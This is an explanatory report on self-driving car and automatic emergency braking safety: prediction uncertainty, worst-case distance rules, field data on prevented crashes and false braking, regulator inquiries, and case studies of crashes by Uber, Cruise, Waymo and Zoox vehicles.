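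The paper restored 90% coverage on turns by enlarging the radius from 20 m to between 30 and 37 m. The engineers had to state in advance how different the new cases might be, which none of the methods can determine. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same kind of enlargement to plan a robot's path when the surroundings differ from the calibration data. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* instead updates the network that assesses safety as the camera images change, without new labels. This cut false alarms in simulated and model-car tests.

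A self-driving car can make its own predictions less reliable by changing how pedestrians behave. Engineers may calibrate its prediction regions on recordings of cars that pass the kerb at 50 km/h, then use them in a car that slows for anyone standing there. Pedestrians see it slow, and more of them cross. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift and proposes recalibrating repeatedly as the car's behaviour changes. But each recalibration changes the car's behaviour again. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in groups of robots, where updating the safety margins can invalidate the guarantee behind them.

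*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, and a predictor that ignores this reaction. Prediction regions calibrated once to contain the pedestrian's path 90% of the time almost never contained it. The paper's method starts with a radius large enough to be safe however the car drives. In each cycle, the car drives 1,000 runs, and engineers measure the errors and shrink the radius, leaving a margin for how much the next change in driving could alter the pedestrian's behaviour. The radius settled at about 0.78 m, compared with 0.54 m for the regions that failed, and the method's regions contained the path at least 90% of the time throughout.

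The margin depends on knowing the most that a person's movement can change when the car's movement changes by a given amount. The team could calculate that maximum because they wrote the pedestrian's rules. A real person may respond to a small change, such as the car slowing slightly, by walking out in front of it.

### Regions too large to drive through

When a predictor is poor, a region large enough to contain the true outcome as often as claimed can be too large to be useful. In the 2026 test of vehicle forecasts, a 90% region 6 s ahead had a radius of 24 m, wider than most city streets. The region for one turning car grew from about 1 m at half a second to 27 m at 6 s. Better predictors have smaller errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports coverage close to its 95% target on highway recordings after conformal correction,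 although its regions also grew as it predicted further ahead.

Part of the problem is the shape of the predicted region. If a pedestrian will either wait or cross, a single circle that covers both futures also covers all the ground between them. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) draws a separate region for each possible future and joins them. Coverage stayed at about 90%, and the combined region was much smaller than a single box in four of five pedestrian scenes. This helps a car choose where to steer, but it helps much less in deciding whether to brake, because one of the regions is still in the road.

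*CoCoNav* (2026), a system for robots moving through crowds, checks each plan against regions that grow and shrink with recent errors. If the plan fails, the system tries a list of fallback actions and then emergency braking. That order is sensible for a slow robot, but in a car, an emergency stop because the region has grown is a false alarm, as harmful as any other.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

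Worst-case rules need neither probabilities nor a record of past errors. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argued that a car can guarantee it will never cause a collision, though not that it will never be in one, because others can always drive into it. Their rules define safe distances and require a car that is closer than the safe distance to start braking within its response time.

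For a car following another in the same lane, the safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are vᵣ and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, at B. The rear car is unlucky enough to be accelerating at a during its response time, and then brakes at b or harder.

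Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h, and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time. If it then brakes at 4 m/s² while the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the required distance is 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1 = 22.8 m, or a gap of 1.6 s.

| Braking of the rear car | Braking of the front car | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 9 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 23 m |
| 2 m/s² (on ice) | 8 m/s² (on dry road) | 51 m |

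The rear car cannot hit the front one if it obeys the rule and both cars stay within the assumed limits. The difficulty is that the required distance depends heavily on those limits. It more than doubles if the designer assumes the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s², and more than doubles again on an icy patch that the car has not detected. Slippery roads were also a common cause of late braking in Zimmermann and colleagues' simulated crashes.

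IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the limits that a safety model for automated driving must assume for the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, such as how fast they may move, how hard they may accelerate or brake, and how long they take to respond. Whoever applies the standard chooses the values. Regulators' models of a careful human driver also use fixed values of this kind.

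### What worst-case rules assume about pedestrians

For a person at the kerb, almost everything depends on what counts as foreseeable. The table shows the highest speed at which a car can pass and still stop in time if it reacts only when the person sets off. It uses the 0.2 s delay and 8 m/s² braking from the running example.

| Assumed behaviour | Standing 1 m from the car's path | Standing 3 m from the car's path |
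|---|---|---|
| Waits while the car has priority | No limit | No limit |
| Walks out at 1.4 m/s | 30 km/h | 112 km/h |
| Hurries out at 2 m/s | 17 km/h | 75 km/h |
| Runs out at 3 m/s | 8 km/h | 46 km/h |

If the car assumes that anyone might run, it has to pass people near the kerb at little more than walking pace. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues make this objection, that worst-case rules are too cautious, against control methods that guard against everything another road user could do. The usual reply is that the rules are meant to cover only reasonable behaviour. But if they exclude pedestrians who run, or who step out when the car has priority, the car is unprepared for people who break the rules of the road, the people pedestrian AEB exists to protect. The fallback planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* has the same gap.

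RSS addresses this too, by treating right of way as something other drivers give and a car may not take, so having priority never entitles a car to hit someone. Once the pedestrian steps out, the car must brake, and it must also swerve if it can do so without causing another collision. It must also slow down where parked cars could hide someone. But the duty to brake starts only when the pedestrian steps out. In the running example, that is too late to avoid hitting the person, yet under the rules the car would have done nothing wrong.

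Whether that is acceptable depends on how the rules are used. When they are used to decide fault after a crash, it can be reasonable to excuse a car for failing to foresee a sudden step. But a car that uses them to decide when to brake gives no weight to the injury a pedestrian could suffer by breaking a rule until the pedestrian has broken it.

Designers can narrow the gap by changing the assumptions from place to place. Outside a school, a car could assume that anyone might run, and on a main road with railings, it could assume that everyone will wait. These assumptions are also predictions about how people behave, and they can be wrong. Their advantage over a network's probabilities is that an outsider can read the assumed speeds, check them against how fast children actually run, and object before the car is on the road.

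## How many crashes does automatic braking prevent, and how often does it brake for nothing?

Millions of cars have had automatic emergency braking (AEB) for a decade, so researchers can judge it by its results. In the United States, cars with AEB run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as comparable cars without it. Cars with pedestrian AEB hit pedestrians and cyclists about 9% less often. Needless braking is much harder to count. In one field study, AEB intervened noticeably about once every 32,000 miles, but that figure includes both justified and needless interventions.

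### Rear-end crashes

One of the largest comparisons comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). Through it, car makers share data with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Nine makers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, and analysts matched these with police crash reports from 16 states.

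PARTS did not know how far each vehicle had driven, so it could not calculate crashes per mile. Instead, it used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which estimates how much cars are on the road from crashes that AEB should not affect, in this case those where another vehicle hit the car from behind. If cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, and cars with AEB did so 51 times, AEB would have prevented 49% of crashes into the vehicle ahead. PARTS also used a regression to adjust for differences between the two groups, such as driver age, weather, speed limit and model year.

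The table shows the reductions in PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025).

| Severity | Rear-end crashes, AEB | Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, pedestrian AEB |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 49.1% | 8.5% (injury crashes only) |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 7.9% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 10.0% |

The 95% range for the reduction in rear-end crashes is 48.5% to 49.7% overall and 36% to 47% for serious or fatal ones. The effect on serious crashes is probably smaller because more of them happen at high speed, where AEB cannot always stop the car in time.

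Systems vary widely around the 49% average. According to IIHS, a system only had to slow the car by 10 mph in one of two low-speed tests, or by 5 mph in both, to fulfil the 2016 pledge. Many current systems do far better. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) put the reduction at 46% for the 2015 to 2017 models and 52% for the 2021 to 2023 models. Models that failed NHTSA's braking tests also prevented fewer crashes on the road. AEB's effectiveness fell by about four percentage points for every extra 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight.

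The effect also depends on the type of vehicle ahead. According to an IIHS study of more than 160,000 crashes, as reported by the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, front crash prevention systems cut rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles by 53%, with motorcycles by 41% and with larger trucks by 38%.

Two weaknesses could bias these comparisons in opposite directions. The PARTS data record whether a car left the factory with AEB but not whether the driver had switched it off, which would make AEB look less effective than it is. The control crashes, which PARTS uses to measure exposure, are ones in which a car is hit from behind, and needless braking can cause them. Equipped cars would then seem to be driven more than they are, making AEB look more effective.

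That second error is probably small. If needless braking caused equipped cars to be hit from behind 1% more often, the true reduction in rear-end crashes would be 48.6% instead of 49.1%. PARTS assumes that AEB doesn't affect how often equipped cars are hit from behind, and cites research that supports this with data on distance travelled.

### Crashes with pedestrians

IIHS had earlier estimated that pedestrian AEB reduced pedestrian crashes by 27%, but found no effect in the dark or at high speed. PARTS estimated a 9% reduction, with a 95% range of 3% to 14%, and the raw counts show that this figure depends heavily on the adjustments.

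| | Hit a pedestrian or cyclist | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pedestrian AEB | 4,168 | 290,485 | 1.43% |
| Without it | 12,883 | 660,072 | 1.95% |

The unadjusted ratios imply that pedestrian AEB prevents 26% of crashes, but cars with the system are newer, and newer cars crash less for other reasons too. Their drivers may also differ in age or drive on different roads. Adjusting for such differences reduced the estimate by about two-thirds. This is a reason to trust any single figure less, though it isn't evidence that the 27% estimate has the same problem.

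The newer work also leaves it unclear whether pedestrian AEB fails in the dark. PARTS found no sign that the effect varied with light or speed limit, but said it may have had too little data to detect a difference. Even the apparent improvement in newer models fell just short of statistical significance.

AEB has a much smaller effect on pedestrian crashes than on rear-end crashes because it has less time to react. A car ahead is already in the lane, so AEB can react to what it measures. A pedestrian often enters the lane from the side, less than a second before the collision, and in the running example the car had to brake before the person moved. Pan and colleagues' last-resort brake was also less reliable against crossing road users than against a braking vehicle.

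The PARTS category also includes cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom some systems were not designed to detect. If a third of the crashes involved people the car could not detect, an average reduction of 8.5% would mean a reduction of about 13% in the other crashes. The first row of the table also counts a crash as a failure if AEB slowed the car but the pedestrian was still hurt. The figure for serious and fatal injuries should include some of the benefit of slowing the car, but it is based on too few crashes to be reliable.

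### Why needless braking leaves no record

Needless braking usually only annoys the driver, so it doesn't lead to a police report the way an injury crash usually does. Nobody can observe what the car would have hit without braking, so researchers estimate false alarms in several ways, each with its own bias.

The cleanest way to measure false alarms is silent operation, in which the software runs in an ordinary car and records when it would have braked, but cannot apply the brakes. Jansson and colleagues tested their Volvo prototype this way. If the driver did nothing after a trigger and no collision followed, the trigger was a false alarm. When the driver brakes soon after a trigger, it is unclear whether the trigger was a false alarm. The method also cannot show how drivers or following cars would have responded to the braking.

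Naturalistic driving studies put cameras and recorders in working vehicles, and reviewers watch the video of each intervention. The reviewers can see whether there was something in the road, but they have to judge whether it was dangerous. They usually review only the moments when the system acted, so they don't count the harms it missed.

Reconstruction relies on data the vehicle stored around a braking event. *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations* (Gong and Wang, 2026) applies fixed criteria to recorded bus data to pick out braking that looks false, then checks it against the time to collision. This method can process far more driving than people could watch, but the recording may contain the same sensor error that made the bus brake. If the radar detected a vehicle that was not there, the stored data could show a short time to collision and make the braking look justified.

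Manufacturers have the best data and seldom have to publish it. In *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), the regulator NHTSA asked the truck maker Daimler for its false-positive requirements and its receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows the share of real dangers a system detects at each false-alarm rate. When NHTSA asked American Honda similar questions, the company filed its data on individual incidents as confidential.

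### Rates from trucks and cars

*Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016) followed 150 heavy trucks from seven companies between 2013 and 2015. The trucks carried collision-avoidance systems from two makers, called A and B in the study. In over 3 million miles, the systems braked by themselves 264 times, and reviewers watched every case. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

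| Maker | Driver had to act to avoid a crash | Real vehicle ahead, but no need to act | Nothing there, or in another lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73 | 160 | 1 | 234 |
| B | 18 | 4 | 8 | 30 |

The trucks braked for nothing at all about once every 330,000 miles. Including the times they braked for a real but harmless vehicle, they braked needlessly about once every 17,000 miles, which accounted for two-thirds of all automatic brakings.

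Only the wider count fits the definition of a false alarm, and even it may be too low. In 97% of the cases where the driver had to act, the driver was looking at the road, and drivers were often already braking when the system stepped in. Some of the 91 brakings in the "had to act" column probably prevented nothing, because the driver would have avoided the crash alone.

Maker A's system almost never braked without a valid target, but it often braked for a harmless vehicle. More than a quarter of maker B's 30 brakings had no valid target, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. The two systems' nine brakings without a valid target barely changed the trucks' speed. They lasted 0.1 s on average for maker A and 0.29 s for maker B, compared with 0.8 to 1.9 s for the other brakings.

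Warnings were false far more often than braking was. Of the 454 sampled alerts for stationary objects, reviewers judged 442 false, often because the radar had picked up something overhead or beside a curve. A system that braked fully on that evidence would have been unusable. The makers' systems warn before they brake, which fits graded thresholds that require stronger evidence for stronger responses.

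These rates describe professional drivers and equipment more than ten years old. The magazine Heavy Duty Trucking (2020) reported an IIHS study in which trucks with AEB had 12% fewer crashes, and trucks with only a collision warning had 22% fewer, than trucks with neither. AEB is unlikely to have made trucks less safe than a warning alone, so the groups probably differed in other ways, such as which companies bought which system.

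*Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2018) collected data by mobile link from 1,021 customers' 2015 Cadillacs, which covered nearly 12 million miles in a year. Each time the automatic braking acted, or the brake assistant boosted a driver's panic braking, the car sent four seconds of data.

| | Rate | One event every |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 1.04 per 10,000 miles | 9,600 miles |
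| Events above 10 mph lasting at least 0.16 s | 0.31 per 10,000 miles | 32,000 miles |

More than half of the events happened at walking or jogging speeds and lasted no longer than 0.08 s, so drivers may not have felt them. A typical car in the study would have one of the longer events every two to three years. Two-thirds of the cars had none.

Without video, the researchers could not tell which braking events were needless. They looked for places where braking happened repeatedly, since a bridge or a metal plate might trigger it every time. They found 55 such places, mostly driveways and car parks, and the repeated braking at each place involved only one car. This is some evidence that a few bad locations were not causing the false alarms, but a thousand cars spread over 46 states seldom pass the same spot. The test would also miss false alarms with a temporary cause, such as a car turning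 out of the lane.

Even if all the longer events had been needless, these cars would have braked needlessly at speed no more than once every 32,000 miles. Drivers seem to have found the rate tolerable, because they left full automatic braking on for 96% of their driving time.

The same study allows a rough comparison of benefit and harm. Its cars had two frontal crashes severe enough to alert the mobile service automatically, and the researchers would have expected about 11 without AEB. If AEB prevented nine severe crashes, the roughly 370 longer events amount to about 40 for each crash prevented. But the comparison used other drivers in another study. In a larger set of cars of the same models, those with the system had only 11% fewer severe frontal crashes than those without it, which would mean about 300 events for each crash prevented.

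Even the 11% may not be due to AEB. The same cars had 17% fewer severe crashes of all kinds, but a system that brakes for the vehicle ahead should reduce frontal crashes more than others. People who chose the system may have driven more carefully. Still, one prevented crash for every 40 to 300 events is roughly consistent with the ratio of 200 used earlier. The real balance is better, because some of the events were justified and 87% involved only light braking or a boost to the driver's own braking.

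### The Tesla inquiry

In late 2021, Tesla owners began telling NHTSA that their cars were braking suddenly on clear highways. The regulator had 99 complaints by the end of that year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened an inquiry into 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2 July 2026).

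According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the braking happened only when drivers were using cruise control or Tesla's more advanced assistance features, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and did not come from automatic emergency braking (AEB). Owners typically described losing 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Losing 15 mph in two seconds, the middle of those ranges, is a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², well short of an emergency stop. Most drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

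Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The company released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA counted 45 reported incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. It found no crashes and judged the demonstrated hazard to be low, but said that closing the inquiry did not rule out a defect.

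The fall from about 300 complaints to three compares different periods, because the 314 is a running total and the later figures cover single years. Complaints were arriving faster in early 2022 than that total suggests, with 215 in the first 47 days of the year, or more than four a day. In 2024 there was about one every eight days.

But the number of complaints does not measure how often the cars braked. NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with events such as a 2021 recall, the opening of the inquiry and the news coverage. Drivers who read that others have had the same trouble are more likely to complain, and after a few years drivers may have learned to keep a foot near the accelerator. The updates probably reduced the braking, but we can't tell from the complaints by how much.

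Complaint counts also depend on who receives the complaints. NHTSA received 1,182 over the whole period, while Tesla received 25,731, about 22 times as many. Neither figure includes drivers who never complained, and one driver may have complained once about dozens of incidents. Calculating a rate of needless braking requires the number of incidents and the distance driven, and complaint counts provide neither.

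### Honda and other inquiries

NHTSA's largest open inquiry into unnecessary automatic braking concerns Honda's AEB. NHTSA opened it in 2022 after 278 complaints, and it covered 1.7 million CR-V and Accord cars (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2022). In April 2024, NHTSA added newer model years and upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage it must complete before it can demand a recall. By then, it had 1,294 complaints. Carrier Management (2024), a trade publication, reported 2,876 complaints and about 3 million vehicles. The larger count probably includes reports made to Honda.

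Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system or its limits. Many owners wrote that dealers could not reproduce the braking or said it was normal. NHTSA has apparently not closed the inquiry or obtained a recall since.

NHTSA has opened similar engineering analyses of other vehicles. *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers Honda's Insight and Passport, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) covers the Volkswagen Atlas, and *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers Daimler's Freightliner and Western Star trucks. The table combines reports to NHTSA and to the manufacturers, counting each vehicle once.

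| Vehicles | Number | Reports | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Alleged crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y (cruise control) | 695,000 | 25,900 | 37 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | about 3,000,000 | 2,876 | 1.0 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,000 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | 156,000 | 264 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Daimler trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 1.4 | 24 |

Tesla's cars have by far the highest rate of reports but are the only vehicles with no crash among their reports. Among the reports on Daimler trucks, one in 14 alleges a crash, and one report involves a death. When NHTSA opened its inquiry into those trucks in 2023, it recorded that drivers had described braking that ranged from a brief touch to a full stop in the lane. A fully stopped truck is a much greater hazard to the traffic behind than a car that loses 15 mph for two seconds. Daimler said the vast majority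 of false brakings were very short and slowed the truck by about 5 mph.

Complaints are more informative when the vehicles compared are nearly alike. NHTSA found that the 2019 Atlas had the highest rate of reports among comparable Volkswagens, while the 2018 Atlas had an unremarkable rate, so it dropped the 2018 cars from the next stage. Daimler offered four AEB systems on the same truck models. Three were versions of its Detroit Assurance system and had similar claim rates. The fourth, Wabco's OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate. The drivers and roads were presumably much the same, so the difference probably comes from the systems.

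### How often needless braking causes a crash

The case for gentle early braking largely fails if one in 100 needless brakings causes a rear-end crash, but the inquiries suggest that the true rate is lower than that. The Tesla reports include no crashes among 25,900 vehicles. If each vehicle had braked needlessly once, the true rate would very likely be below one in 8,000. It is probably lower still, because drivers who crash have more reason to report it than drivers who were only startled. This evidence covers moderate braking on highways with a driver ready to override it, and does not apply to a truck that brakes suddenly to a full stop.

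According to Automotive Report's *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of General Motors’ Cruise*, NHTSA analysed 7,632 reports of hard braking by robotaxis from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, and found 10 crashes with four injuries, or about one crash for every 760 brakings. Partial braking is gentler, but if it caused crashes at that rate, each doing 100 units of harm, its threshold would rise from 0.27% to about 0.6%. That is still easily low enough for a car to act before a pedestrian steps out.

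In August 2024, Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis for unexpected braking, although crashes were rare. It updated their software to change how the cars perceived other road users, predicted their movements and planned their own.

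## What happened when driverless cars misjudged people?

In most of the well-documented cases, a driverless car detected the other road user in time but predicted the wrong movement. An Uber test car that killed a woman in 2018 had tracked her for 5.6 s but predicted that she would be in its path only in the last 1.2 s. Robotaxis from Cruise, Waymo and Zoox later collided with vehicles whose movements their software had misjudged. Cruise and Zoox also recalled software that made the opposite error, braking hard when it didn't need to, after other road users ran into the back of their cars.

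### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 was driving itself at about 45 mph through Tempe, Arizona, using software that Uber was developing. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The table shows how the software classified her and where it expected her to go, based on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

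| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
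| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software forecast an object's path partly from how it classified the object. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. It could use measured speed to project the path of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, so it had no movement to extrapolate.

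The pedestrian was walking towards the car's lane throughout. Even the simplest forecast, that she would keep her speed and direction, would probably have shown several seconds before impact that she would be in front of the car. Instead, 1.5 s before impact, the software planned to steer round her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 s before impact, that path was no longer possible.

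The software now registered an emergency, which Uber defined as needing to brake harder than 7 m/s² or to increase braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms could make the car manoeuvre violently and unnecessarily. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a collision less severe.

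The limit on how quickly braking could build up probably mattered as much as the one-second wait. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 m away and doing 43 mph. At the limit of 5 m/s³, braking would have taken 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s². By a rough calculation, braking at once within Uber's limits would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 to 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and no wait, the calculated impact speed is about 23 mph, and the chance of serious injury on Monfort and Mueller's curve falls from 80% to 28%.

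A correct forecast 2.6 s before impact would have helped far more. The car was still about 50 m away, and braking at about 5 m/s² would have stopped it in time, just within both limits.

Uber relied on the operator to prevent harm when the car failed to. She spent about a third of the drive looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

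The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's software switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. In the simulations, its system warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and braked at 1.4 s, avoiding her in 17 variations and hitting her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but they suggest that its simpler production system could have prevented her death.

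Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. In the previous 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The investigators did not record how many of those 25 followed needless braking, so the figure shows only that drivers behind the test cars were a hazard.

After the crash, Uber stopped discarding an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, removed the one-second wait, and let the car brake hard to reduce an impact it could not prevent. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. When Uber reran the crash data through its newer software, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 s before impact and began braking more than 4 s before impact, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber made these changes in response to this crash,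 so the replay is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian.

Uber also said that dropping the wait had not increased false alarms. At that point it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so it can wait much longer before it has to brake.

### Vehicles that did not behave as usual

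On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left in San Francisco as an oncoming car approached at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the middle of the junction. The oncoming car went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear right side.

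The other car's lane made a right turn seem likely, but its speed was evidence against one, because drivers normally slow well below 40 mph to turn. The Cruise car also braked to a stop in the junction, which was safe only if the forecast was correct. A planner that had prepared for both possibilities might have looked for a path that was clear either way.

Cruise suspended such left turns, reduced the area its cars served, and released new software on 6 July that it said would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. It called the event exceptional, the only one in 123,560 driverless left turns of this type. A single event in that many turns is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 22,000 to one in 5 million.

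The following March, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a hinge. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of it, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow, even as the bus slowed down, so the car braked too late.

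The sensors could detect the part of the bus that the car was about to hit, and that part was slowing. A simpler rule based on the distance to the bus and the closing speed would have responded to the slowing, as ordinary automatic emergency braking does. Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release ten weeks before the crash and updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after it.

Cars in a fleet can repeat the same error, as two Waymo cars did in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the neighbouring lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software wrongly predicted the pickup's motion, and a Waymo car behind it in that lane hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative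 speed, and nobody was hurt.

The filing does not give the path that the software had forecast. The second crash is easier to explain, because two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas two human drivers who meet the same odd vehicle may judge it differently. Shared software also means that one correction can be applied to every car. Waymo began updating its 444 affected vehicles nine days after the crashes and finished within about a month.

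In Tempe and in both Cruise crashes, the software expected a road user to do what its type normally does. It expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane, cars in a right-turn lane to turn right, and the back of a bus to follow the front. These expectations are nearly always right, but they fail when a person or vehicle does something unusual. The car's measurements can correct them only if the software gives those measurements enough weight.

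### Hard braking and the people behind

NHTSA investigated Cruise for braking too readily while Cruise was correcting forecasts that made its cars brake too late. The earlier estimate of one crash for every 760 hard brakings is based on all 7,632 hard brakings counted in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), whether or not they were appropriate. If only a tenth were needless and all ten crashes followed those, the rate would be one crash for every 76 needless brakings. On the earlier assumptions about harm, that rate would raise the threshold for partial braking from 0.27% to about 3.6%, rather than to 0.6%.

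All four crashes that injured someone involved a vulnerable road user, the regulator's term for people such as pedestrians and cyclists who have no vehicle body to protect them.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three possible causes for the braking. The software could mispredict the path of someone following closely, the sensors could lose precision at short range, or the car could react to an unrelated risk ahead. In the first case, braking makes a collision more likely because it shortens the gap to the person behind.

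Cruise filed the recall at NHTSA's request but disagreed with the agency's conclusion. The company counted eight related collisions over more than two years and argued that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. The filing gives no figures for that comparison. NHTSA closed the inquiry after the recall, citing Cruise data showing less hard braking after the company's updates.

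### Zoox's two recalls

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled its software in March 2025 for braking too hard and again in May 2025 for a wrong prediction. Zoox's chronology, filed with the March recall, describes two crashes, four days apart, in April 2024. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist was apparently trying to overtake a Zoox test car when the car braked hard for a cyclist alongside it. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another test car and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked. Both motorcycles hit the cars from behind. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists four collisions that Zoox's hard braking contributed to. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries.

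The May recall followed a crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), when another vehicle crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would keep going. Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash* reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered right, predicting that the other car would pull across. The other car stopped and stayed in the shoulder lane, and the robotaxi then braked hard but could not avoid it.

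| | March 2025 recall | May 2025 recall |
|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Braked hard for a cyclist alongside, and for a passing motorcycle | Slowed and steered right to avoid a car leaving a driveway |
| What the other person did | Kept out of the car's way | Stopped and yielded |
| Who hit whom | Motorcycles hit the back of the Zoox cars | The robotaxi hit the other car |
| Injuries | Three of four collisions | None |
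| Time from crash to new software | Three months for test cars, over six for driverless ones | Eight to nine days |

In both cases, the software acted on a danger that did not materialise, and the action led to the collision, though one looks like an overreaction and the other like a misjudgement. Gentler braking would have reduced the harm to the motorcyclists. In Las Vegas, the car steered to one side based on a forecast that deserved less confidence. Slowing without steering would have left more time to respond to either possibility.

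Zoox found that the May fault could cause a collision only above 40 mph. Below that speed, the car presumably still had room to brake once the forecast proved wrong. The company resumed driverless operation in slower areas within two days and kept the faster Las Vegas routes closed until it updated the software.

Zoox released its fix for hard braking to its test cars on 30 July 2024, and the software in the May recall went on the road from 1 August. Neither filing shows whether the fix, which made the cars brake less readily, contributed to the overconfident forecast, and the two may be unrelated. But a change that reduces needless braking can also make a car more likely to miss braking it needs to do, and a company that makes such a change has to check for that.

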